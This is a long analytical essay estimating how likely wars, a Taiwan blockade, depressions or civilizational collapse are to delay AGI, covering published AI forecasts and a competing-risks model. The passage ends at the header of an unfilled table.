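To build AGI, AI companies mostly need to adopt AI themselves, and they have adopted it much faster than everyone else. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure comes from the company that sells Claude, and writing code isn't the same as doing research. Even so, the contrast with ordinary firms is large, since Anthropic's engineers don't need to persuade a hospital board or wait for a new law before they change how they work.

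Slow adoption could still delay AGI if disappointing sales made investors withdraw. It could also deprive AI of experience. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. Second Thoughts also raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI in a laboratory cut off from the world. If so, every hospital or law firm that hesitates to use AI also slows its improvement.

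An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose AGI is eight years away, and two of those years depend on experience that AI can gain only from being used. Businesses and governments then need another ten years to adopt AGI widely enough for it to count as transformative. If adoption is half as fast, the two years of experience become four, so AGI arrives after ten years instead of eight, a delay of two years. The ten years of later adoption become twenty, so transformative AI arrives after thirty years instead of eighteen, a delay of twelve years.

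The gap would be smaller if AGI needed much more real-world experience, or if AGI systems could run new companies without waiting for old ones to change. But unless nearly all the remaining work depends on adoption, AGI should be delayed less than transformative AI, so the breakdown condition is weaker for transformative AI. In 2045, AGI could already exist while hospitals, courts and ministries were still working out how to use it, and that delay would not be a sign that any of them had broken down.

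## How likely a breakdown is before advanced AI arrives

A forecast of breakdown is only useful if people could later agree on whether the breakdown happened. "Trade collapses" is too vague for that, so a forecaster might instead use "Taiwan's exports of leading-edge chips fall by 80% for a year." The forecaster can then look for past cases, adjust for what has changed, and convert the result into a hazard rate.

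### Weakened international bodies

Since 1977, permanent members of the UN Security Council have left one of the UN's specialized agencies at least eight times, a rate of about 16% a year. On 22 January 2026, for example, the United States formally left the World Health Organization, which had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the international bodies founded since 1815 had ceased to exist.

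Such news is only weak evidence that civilization is starting to collapse, because weakenings of this kind are common even when no collapse follows. Suppose one happens in 90% of the decades that don't end in collapse and in all of the decades that do. Someone who had put the chance of collapse at 1% should then raise it to only 1.1% after seeing one.

The League of Nations is the usual example of withdrawals from an international body preceding a war. Japan and Germany left it in 1933 and Italy in 1937, and a world war followed. Those departures were alarming mainly because all three governments wanted to be free to conquer territory. The United States, by contrast, left the World Health Organization over its handling of the pandemic and the size of the American contribution. Weak international bodies may still make war somewhat more likely. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued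 that differences in international order explain much of why some periods are more peaceful than others. If he was right, estimates of the risk of war should already include this effect, and a forecaster who added it separately would count it twice.

### An invasion or blockade of Taiwan

Forecasters consider the loss of access to Taiwan's chip factories the most likely serious breakdown. In mid-June 2026, bettors on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 at 15.5%, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). By 29 July it was 13%, according to Orrery's contract tracker, *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. A play-money market, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, stood at 32% in May. The 2030 figure is higher because it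 covers a longer period, and both markets work out at 9–10% a year.

Metaculus forecasts have been less steady. In July 2025, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) showed a 20% chance of an invasion by the start of 2028, 30% by 2030 and 41% by 2035. By November, the 2028 forecast had fallen to 10%, or about 5% a year. According to the rules as reproduced on Manifold, an invasion counts once as few as 1,000 Chinese military personnel have deployed to Taiwan to put the main island under Beijing's rule.

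All of these rates are far above the historical rate. China did not invade Taiwan's main island in any of the 76 years from 1950 to 2025, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/78 chance of an invasion in the next year, or 1.3%. A higher figure makes sense, because China could not have invaded for most of that time. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites China's new landing barges, its exercises with civilian ferries that the military could use, and Xi Jinping's age, since he is in his seventies and would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

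But there are also reasons to think 9–10% is too high. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, argued in March that Xi's dismissal of senior commanders had left too few people in charge of the armed forces, and that China might be losing both the ability and the urgency to attack. Improve the News (2026) quotes an assessment, apparently from US intelligence agencies, that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification.

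Betting prices for unlikely events also tend to stay too high when the bet takes a long time to pay. In July, a trader who thought the chance of an invasion was 8% could have bet against it at 87 cents per dollar of payout. The expected return over the next 17 months would have been about 4% a year, roughly what a safe government bond pays, so the trader had little reason to bet. Some platforms pay interest on long bets, which reduces the problem. People with local knowledge are also mostly missing from these markets. dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026) notes that China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau all prohibit such betting.

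A prediction market's price can fall without traders becoming more optimistic. In January 2026, Polymarket put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that year at 13%, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026). By May the figure was 7%. Even if the yearly risk had stayed the same, the price should have fallen to about 9%, because a third of the year had passed without an invasion.

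China could also cut off the chips without invading. In November 2025, forecasters on a separate Metaculus question put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% by 2030 and 70% by 2035, or about 12% a year, though only 90 people had answered. A blockade might last only weeks. Milder pressure has already begun. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reports that China's coast guard has patrolled permanently east of Taiwan since June, and that Chinese customs have held up germanium and quartz products, delaying makers of chipmaking equipment by several months.

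An invasion chance of about 5% a year seems reasonable for the next few years. Perhaps half of invasions would stop most chip exports for a year or more, since some might fail quickly or leave the factories intact. Adding 0.5% a year for a long blockade brings the chance of the chip trade closing to about 3% a year. The one-half figure is a guess, and any total from 1% to 6% a year would be defensible.

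### World war and the long peace

A world war could halt the chip trade, start a depression or, at worst, end industrial civilization. The political scientist Jack Levy catalogued wars among the great powers since 1495 and counted ten "general wars", in which nearly all of those powers fought. The last ended in 1945, so there were ten in 450 years, or about a 2.2% chance of one each year.

There has been no war between great powers in the 81 years since the Second World War ended. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period "the long peace". In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war has really declined, and he credited much of the decline to trade, democracy and changing attitudes to violence. Others credit nuclear weapons. If any of these explanations is right, the rate of great-power wars before 1945 is too high an estimate of the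 rate today.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that a process that never changed could have produced both the world wars and the quiet decades after them. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. In 2020, the statisticians Céline Cunen and Nils Lid Hjort and the political scientist Håvard Nygård used a different method and found that wars had probably become less deadly since about 1965.

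Clauset's data are too sparse to show whether the risk has fallen, though people sometimes cite him as having shown that it hasn't. A forecaster should therefore give some weight to both possibilities. At the old rate of 2.2% a year, the chance of 81 years without a general war was 16%. If the rate dropped to a quarter of that in 1945, the chance was 64%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be about 80% confident in the lower one. Weighting the rates by those probabilities gives about 0.9% a year.

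Forecasters arrive at nearly the same number. In early September 2026, Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22%, or 1.1% a year, based on about 3,300 forecasters. The war must kill at least 10 million people to count. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) also reported 22% in April 2022, but that forecast covered four more years, so the implied yearly risk has risen slightly. The forecast reached 31% in late 2024.

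Some surveys sound much more alarming. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?* cites a poll by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in which 40% of respondents expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability of one. If those respondents each thought a war 60% likely and the rest thought it 10% likely, the average estimate would be 30%.

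Only part of the 22% belongs in a forecast of delay, because some of those wars would start after AGI had arrived. Metaculus users even list the approach of AGI among the reasons to expect a world war. A more relevant Metaculus question is *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* In November 2024 the forecast was 10%. That includes any world war up to five years after AGI, so the chance of one before AGI must be lower. The forecast is not very reliable, though, because it comes from only 36 people.

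### Depressions and failed states

The economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa collected national records going back to 1870 and looked for falls of at least 10% in output or consumption per person. A typical country had about a 3.5% chance of entering such a slump each year. The average slump reduced output or consumption per person by a little over a fifth and took about three and a half years to reach its lowest point.

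That rate is much too high for a world depression, because most of these slumps affected one country or came with a war. Between 2007 and 2013, for example, Greece lost about a quarter of its output, while world output fell only briefly, in 2009. A world depression can reasonably be defined as a 10% fall in world output per person that takes more than three years to recover. Since 1870, only the 1930s clearly meet that definition outside the world wars. One case in about 155 years is 0.6% a year, and Laplace's rule gives 1.3%. Central banks now lend freely in a panic and governments insure bank deposits, which helped to contain the crisis of 2008. But a war over Taiwan or a crash in AI shares could start another depression, so 1% a year seems about right.

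State failure is more common than world depression, but it mostly happens in countries that have little to do with AI. The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, studied civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of government since 1955. In a typical year, about 2% of countries entered such a crisis. The risk was highest in partial democracies with bitter factional politics, and high infant mortality also raised it.

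The chip trade depends most on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, all of which have low infant mortality and strong governments. South Korea had military coups in 1961 and 1979–80, but none of the five has completely lost central authority since 1955, a record covering more than 350 country-years. A war could cause such a loss, but the estimates for war already include most of that risk.

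### Civilizational collapse

Industrial civilization has never collapsed worldwide, so estimates of this risk depend heavily on judgement. The largest organized attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued about them and revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that, by 2100, some event would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median expert gave 20%. Arguing did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

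Much of their disagreement was about AI. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe at about 2%, and experts put it at 12%. A disaster caused by advanced AI can't be the reason advanced AI arrived late, so forecasts of delay should mostly exclude it. That leaves about 7% for superforecasters and 8% for experts, or roughly 0.1% a year for both. These figures are approximate, because medians can't be subtracted exactly and the 12% comes from AI specialists alone. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from nuclear war at 4%, more than half of their remaining risk, and experts put it at 8%, roughly all of theirs.

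A group of 26 forecasters on Metaculus was more pessimistic. In July 2025, *How much will world population decline after World War 3* (2021) had a median forecast of a 4.65% decline, which would be terrible but far from the end of industrial society. The forecasters also gave a one in four chance that a world war would reduce the population by more than 38.5%. Combined with a 22% chance of one, that implies a 5.5% chance of such a disaster before 2050. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a lower chance to a much smaller nuclear death toll over a period twice as long. The tournament deserves more weight because its group was larger and put in more effort.

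Deaths are also an imperfect measure of collapse. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within about five years, yet most of its kingdoms survived. But chipmaking could end with fewer deaths if power grids failed for long enough. World electricity output would be a better measure, and a fall of more than half that lasts ten years would clearly count as collapse. Since counting deaths can overstate collapse in some cases and understate it in others, 0.1% a year is a fair estimate for collapse as well.

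The table collects these estimates. The last column assumes constant rates for nine years.

| Event | Test | Past cases | Chance per year | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened international body | A permanent member of the Security Council leaves a UN specialized agency | At least 8 since 1977 | 16% | 79% |
| Closed chip trade | Taiwan's exports of leading-edge chips fall by 80% for a year | None | 3% | 24% |
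| World war | Nearly all the great powers fight and at least 10 million people die | 10 general wars since 1495, most with fewer deaths | 1% | 9% |
| World depression | World output per person falls by 10% and takes over three years to recover | 1 since 1870, outside the world wars | 1% | 9% |
| Civilizational collapse | World electricity output falls by half for ten years | None | 0.1% | 1% |

Adding these rates would overstate the risk, because one war could cause everything in the last four rows. The chance that at least one of those four happens is somewhere between 3% and 5% a year. Some closures and depressions would slow AI development without interrupting it for years, so the chance of institutional breakdown is lower, perhaps 2% a year. Most of that risk comes from Taiwan, and it should fall in the 2030s as more factories open elsewhere.

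### How quickly societies collapse

Past civilizations usually took a long time to fall. The cities of the southern Maya lowlands emptied over more than a century, and the Western Roman Empire lost its last emperor about a century after its first serious troubles with the Goths. A modern collapse that took 50 years to stop chipmaking would have to have begun by 2000 to stop it by 2050. For a date that close, a forecaster should count only fast collapses and slow ones that are already well advanced.

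Complex production can disappear much faster than the society around it. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins writes that potters in Britain stopped using the wheel within a few decades of the end of Roman rule, and nobody there used it again for almost 300 years. Selling wheel-made pots to distant customers depended on coins, roads and safe markets. Chip production depends on far more, so it could stop early in a decline that otherwise took generations.

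Ancient examples may also be a poor guide because ancient societies had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear war could do most of its damage within hours, and a famine could follow within a year or two. A modern state can also collapse quickly without a war. The Soviet Union was a superpower in 1985 and had ceased to exist by the end of 1991. But its successor states kept power stations and universities running, and the computer industry in the rest of the world was barely affected.

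So the 0.1% a year for collapse should refer mainly to sudden disasters, and to declines that break the chip trade early.

### Scoring a forecast of collapse

Prediction markets can understate the risk of collapse because winning bets may not be paid. Suppose the chance of a collapse is 10%, and that after one there is only a one-in-five chance that the exchange survives and pays in money that still has value. A contract that promises $1 in the event of a collapse is then worth about 2 cents to a buyer, so its price will imply a 2% risk. Traders who think the risk is 10% gain nothing by bidding the price up.

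Forecasting sites that award points have the same difficulty. To settle the world-war question, Metaculus may need figures on the size of national economies, and the rules that Manifold reproduces list the IMF, the World Bank, the United Nations and the CIA as sources. A severe enough war might close all four. A forecaster who cares only about points would also do best to forecast a zero chance of collapse, because that forecast scores perfectly in every future where forecasts are still scored.

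Market prices can overstate the odds of milder events. A payout during a depression is especially valuable because many people will have lost their jobs or savings, so buyers may pay more than the odds justify, as they do for fire insurance. An invasion of Taiwan probably wouldn't stop an exchange in another country from paying, so the scoring problem barely affects the price of bets on an invasion.

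The tournament's organizers got around the problem partly by rewarding participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, which they could score within months instead of waiting until 2100. But this rewards agreement, so it can't correct a mistake the whole group shares. The organizers also asked questions that would be settled sooner, to see who forecast well. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the questions settled by 2025, it found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

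## How published AI forecasts treat war, depression and collapse

A reader who wants to add a 2% yearly risk of breakdown to a published AGI forecast first has to check whether the forecast already includes that risk. Some forecasters tell people to ignore breakdown, some count it as a cause of delay, and many never mention it. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the technology and still publish different headline dates.

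### The assumption in the researcher surveys

The best-known surveys of AI researchers include an instruction to assume that no breakdown occurs. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, and to estimate when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts reports in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that it modelled its question on theirs but set a higher standard, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

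AI Impacts told respondents to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". It describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, and the 2024 round probably kept the instruction too.

People often drop the condition when they report the results. The abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey's finding of a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, without mentioning the condition. The abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) includes it when giving the 2023 survey's 50% date of 2047. Portfolio then reported the 2024 survey's date of 2042 without it. Anyone who read only the 2017 abstract or the Portfolio article would reasonably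 take the date for an all-things-considered forecast.

The instruction is also vague. It refers to science as a whole, and science continued through both world wars. A respondent might not count a blockade of Taiwan as a major disruption to science, even though it would cut AI developers off from their chips. Whether they counted a treaty banning AGI as a "negative" disruption might depend on their opinion of it. So it isn't clear exactly which futures the 2047 date leaves out.

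### Whether disruption explains the later date

AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, without telling them to assume that science continued undisrupted. In 2023 their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Grace and colleagues mention one possible reason for the gap, which is that respondents may have expected a major disruption to science. If that were the reason, their answers would amount to a very pessimistic forecast of breakdown.

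Disruption is unlikely to explain the difference between the 2023 survey's forecasts for every task and for every occupation. For every task, the survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, or about 30% by 2037 if we interpolate linearly. For every occupation, it gave only 10% by 2037. To explain that difference, disruption would have to prevent two thirds of the successes that would otherwise have happened by 2037. That would require a risk of at least 7.5% a year, nearly four times the 2% estimate for institutional breakdown.

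The 2016 results are even harder to explain by disruption. When AI Impacts asked what AI would be able to do within 20 years, the median answer was a 10% chance that it could do every task and a 0.01% chance that it could do every occupation. To explain that gap, disruption would have to prevent AI from reaching the second milestone in 999 of every 1,000 cases where it reached the first. The ratio is rough because the medians come from different groups of people, but no sensible forecast of war or depression could explain a thousandfold difference.

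The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing one very difficult job probably makes full automation seem further away. In 2016, the median researcher expected it to take 50 years to automate AI research but 40 to automate every task. These estimates contradict each other, because automating every task would include the tasks that make up AI research.

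The form of the question also makes a large difference. In 2023, respondents who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Both groups had the same instruction about disruption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

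### Other conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Futures with wars still count if they meet this condition. For example, if a war over Taiwan delayed AGI from 2045 to 2070, that future would be included with a date of 2070. The condition excludes only futures with no AGI this century, to which the median expert gave a 20% chance. Civilizational collapse could cause such a future, but AGI might also prove too difficult, or governments might keep a ban in place.

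Including those futures moves the 50% date to the point where the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it passes 62.5% in about 2057. The condition therefore makes the headline date about seven years earlier, and the risk of breakdown accounts for only part of that difference.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes both breakdown and deliberate restraint, such as a company pausing training. Excluding breakdown hardly matters for a date as close as 2027, because a risk of 2% a year has little time to add up. Excluding restraint matters more, given how many pauses AI companies announced in 2026.

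Metaculus's main AGI question simply asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Taken at face value, it calls for an all-things-considered forecast. A war that delays AGI should move the forecast later, and a collapse that prevents it should count as later than any date. In practice, forecasters who want points may ignore a collapse that would end the scoring, but with a median of November 2030 and a collapse risk of about 0.1% a year, this makes almost no difference. It would matter more for a forecast that stretched over centuries. (Metaculus also has a question that combines AGI with global conflict.)

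The table shows how each forecast should treat two possible futures.

| Forecast | Headline | Condition | A war delays AGI from 2045 to 2070 | A collapse prevents AGI for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, every task | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major negative disruption | Left out, if the war disrupts science | Left out |
| AI Impacts 2023, every occupation | 50% by 2116 | None about disruption | Counts as 2070 | Counts as never |
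| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50% by 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Counts as 2070 | Left out |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Left out | Left out |
| Metaculus | 50% by November 2030 | None in the question's title | Counts as 2070 | Counts as later than any date, if anyone is left to score it |

Personal forecasts often don't state their assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Its reasons for a later date include a limit to current methods, poor long-term memory, and a shortage of computing power from about 2028. For dates after 2045, the main reason is that the author might be "fundamentally wrong about everything". War and depression are not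 among the reasons. If the risk of a breakdown is 2% a year, the chance of one is about 15% by 2034 and 32% by 2045, so the omission matters more for the later date, although AGI could well arrive before any breakdown.

### A forecast that includes derailment

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* takes the opposite approach and assigns a separate probability to each kind of derailment. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote it in 2023 for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

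The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be in use on a large scale by 2043 and must do physical as well as mental work. They call this "transformative AGI", which is closer to transformative AI than to what most forecasters mean by AGI.

They list ten things that must all happen, estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

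| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
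| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The forecast gives a 40% chance of a serious war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2042, for a 30% chance of derailment by war. It assumes one depression every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and a 50% chance that a depression would cause enough delay. It also predicts that progress in AI and biotechnology will make natural pandemics less dangerous and engineered ones more likely.

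The forecast gives about a 60% chance of avoiding war, pandemics and depressions (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95). If all three were impossible, the final estimate would rise from 0.4% to only about 0.7%. Dropping the requirement for robots would raise it by the same amount. The first five steps, all about technology and production, have already reduced the probability to 1.1%.

The paper's long timeline does not support the breakdown condition. On its figures, there is a 99.6% chance that transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043, but only about a 0.27% chance that it will fail to arrive because of a war, pandemic or depression. If 2043 came without transformative AGI, the chance that one of those three had prevented it would be about one in 370.

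The war estimate is reasonable for 2023. A 40% chance over 20 years is about 2.5% a year, close to the 3% estimated above for a closure of the chip trade. The pandemic estimate looks too high. It implies a chance of about 0.5% a year that a pandemic delays AGI past the deadline. AI development continued through Covid-19, which killed millions of people, so a pandemic would have to be much worse to interrupt the work for years.

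### If AGI is five years away

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will come late in that period, which leaves nearly 20 years in which a war could interrupt the work. They advise readers who expect AGI within 5 to 10 years to use lower estimates of the odds of derailment.

The adjustment is simple if the yearly risk of war is constant. A 40% chance of war in 20 years leaves a 60% chance of peace. The chance of peace for five years is the fourth root of 0.6, or 88%, so the chance of war is about 12%. Multiplying by 75% gives a 9% chance of derailment by war, compared with 30% over 20 years. The same method works for pandemics and depressions:

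| Years until AGI would arrive | Derailed by war | Derailed by a pandemic | Derailed by a depression | Escapes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 17% | 5% | 2.5% | 77% |
| 5 | 9% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 87% |

Even 9% is too high if the deadline is still 2043. The 75% is the chance that a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, which is less likely when AGI is due long before then. If AGI is due in 2031, a war would have to delay it by about 12 years. Losing Taiwan's factories would probably restrict the chip supply for three to eight years, so most wars would not delay AGI that long. If a quarter of them did, the chance of derailment by war would be 3%.

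The 9% is about right for someone whose deadline is also about five years away. A forecast of AGI by 2031 leaves almost no time for recovery, so nearly any serious war before AGI would make it wrong.

### Objections to the multiplication

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The arithmetic is correct, but people have to estimate each later step's probability as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and they may not adjust enough. If they give each of ten steps a 60% chance, the total is 0.6%, but if the right figure for each is 80%, the total is 11%.

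They reply that they did adjust. They assume that a world on course for transformative AGI will build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world. They also expect a higher risk of regulation and war in such a world, because governments and workers would feel threatened. In one of their examples, the United States invents AGI, and Russia lashes out because it sees that it may soon lose its export markets and military power.

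But the war estimate doesn't seem to take the earlier steps fully into account. Much of it depends on Taiwan, but the calculation assumes that by that point industry has expanded chip production enormously, and many of the new factories would probably be outside Taiwan. When critics pointed this out, one of the pair agreed that their estimate might be based too closely on where factories are now. The regulation estimate has a similar problem. Strict rules would slow the technical steps too, so a world that has completed those steps by 2043 probably didn't have strict rules.

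Critics also questioned the order of the steps. They argued that if the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of being finished by 2043, then in the rare futures where they are, it will mostly be just before the deadline. That would leave little time for a war to interfere, yet the last five steps put the combined chance of derailment at 62%. The reply was that the steps are not chronological. The calculation starts with the chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 if nothing derailed it, then lowers that figure to account for derailment. A war in 2030 can therefore derail a project that would have succeeded in 2042.

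That reply answers the objection about time, but it weakens the case for a higher risk of war. Russia has little reason to attack in 2030 over an American AGI that won't exist until 2040. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect an expensive early form of AGI to precede the transformative kind, so rivals could feel threatened for a few years before the latter arrives. But this would add to the ordinary risk of war only in those years.

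A more basic objection is that the steps can compensate for one another. A relay team can beat its average time even if one runner is slow. If each of four runners has a 50% chance of beating his own average, all four will do so only 6% of the time, but the team should beat its average about half the time. Similarly, unusually efficient algorithms could make AI cheap to run on ordinary chips and reduce the number of chips the world needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this within the cost step by combining a range of estimates for software with a range for hardware. They also let the number of chips required vary widely. But since the same uncertainty affects both steps, a world that easily meets the cost target should have much better than a 46% chance of making enough chips.

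The calculation is also one-sided, because it includes shocks that slow AI down but gives no separate probability to shocks that speed it up, such as a race between governments, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI that makes important discoveries. If each of these three had a 5% chance of enabling a project to meet the 2043 date when it otherwise would not, the chance that at least one did so would be 14%, and the final estimate would rise from 0.4% to more than 14%. With a 1% chance each, the estimate would still be about 3%. The 5% figure is generous, since many of those projects would otherwise miss the date by decades. In reply to this objection, one of the paper's two authors accepted that including such shocks was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

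### The technical estimates since 2023

Their most doubtful estimates now are the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for fast learning, at least for mental work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best AI systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its software by November 2026, and AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 5.7 days of work for each day a person worked.

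These results don't settle either step. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Progress on software may also be weak evidence of progress in other work. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours, but still put AGI at 2050.

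The fast-learning step depends heavily on the type of work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that many skills require a learner to act, see the result and try again, which takes time in the real world. This objection is weak for programming, because a program can test its own code thousands of times a day. It is stronger for a robot learning to look after small children, because nobody would let it make thousands of mistakes.

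The 16% for running costs also looks low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base it on an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 computing operations a second, although they allow for AGI needing far more or far less. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were writing, does about 10^15 operations a second and rents for a few dollars an hour. On Carlsmith's figure, one H100 could do the work of a brain with the right software, whereas on theirs it would take at least 100,000, costing hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour. AI's success at research tasks suggests that the lower figure is closer for much mental work, but AI may need more computing power for the tasks it still can't do.

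The evidence from AI companies has little bearing on the 60% for robots. AGI in the usual sense covers only cognitive tasks, so a forecast of it should leave out that step.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own probabilities and predict that they will find it hard to get a total above 10%. If someone raises the probability for algorithms to 90%, fast learning to 80%, running costs to 60%, and chips and power to 70%, and leaves the rest unchanged, the total for transformative AGI by 2043 becomes 6.8%. Without the risk of war, pandemics and depressions it would be 11.4%, so those three lower the total by 4.6 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point in the original estimate. If the same person also expects AGI within five years and uses the lower derailment odds in the table above, the total rises to about 10%, and the three risks lower it by 1.4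 points.

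## How to combine the probability of breakdown with the probability of AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied their AGI forecast by the probability of avoiding breakdown. That works if AGI is due at a known date. But most forecasters are uncertain about the date by decades, and the later AGI comes, the more time there is for a war or depression to happen first. A more general method is to treat AGI and breakdown as events that could each happen in any year, and calculate the probability that each comes first.

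Statisticians call events like these competing risks. For example, if a cancer patient dies of a heart attack, nobody learns when the cancer would have killed them. Similarly, if a war ended AI research in 2032, nobody would learn when AGI would otherwise have arrived.

### A model with two rates

Let a be the hazard rate of AGI and b the hazard rate of breakdown. The simplest model assumes that both rates are constant, that the two events are unrelated, and that a breakdown halts AI development until date T. The last assumption makes the survival condition true by definition, so the model can test only the breakdown condition.

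It also limits which breakdowns count. The earlier estimate of 2% a year covers any breakdown that interrupts frontier development for years, but most of that risk comes from Taiwan, and chip supply would probably recover within three to eight years. If one in four of these breakdowns stopped the work for 25 years, b would be 0.5% a year. That figure and the values of a below are chosen to illustrate how the answer changes.

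Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures starting in late 2026, with a at 5% and b at 0.5%. After a year, about 49 have AGI, 5 have had a breakdown, and 946 have had neither. The same proportions apply to the remaining 946 the next year, and so on. By late 2051, AGI has come first in 679 futures, breakdown has come first in 68, and neither has happened in 253. There is no AGI in 68 + 253 = 321 futures, or 32%. Breakdown has come first in 68 of those 321, or 21%.

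The formulas are short. The overall hazard is the sum of the separate ones, as *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) explains, so the chance that neither event happens in T years is

S = e^(−(a+b)T)

where e is about 2.718. (The rates apply continuously here, so a rate of 20% a year gives an 18% chance in any single year.) If something has happened, the chance that it was AGI depends only on the relative size of the two rates:

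- AGI first: a/(a+b) × (1 − S)
- Breakdown first: b/(a+b) × (1 − S)
- Neither: S

These formulas are a special case of the general formula in *High-Dimensional Variable Selection and Prediction under Competing Risks* (2017), which multiplies each event's rate by the chance that no event has happened yet and adds up the results over time. With no end date, S shrinks to zero and AGI comes first with probability a/(a+b). In the example, that is 5/5.5, or 91%.

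### Why the answer depends on confidence in fast progress

The table gives results for three views of AI progress, all with b at 0.5% and T 25 years away.

| View of AI progress | AGI within 25 years if breakdown were impossible | No AGI after 25 years | Share of those in which breakdown came first |
|---|---|---|---|
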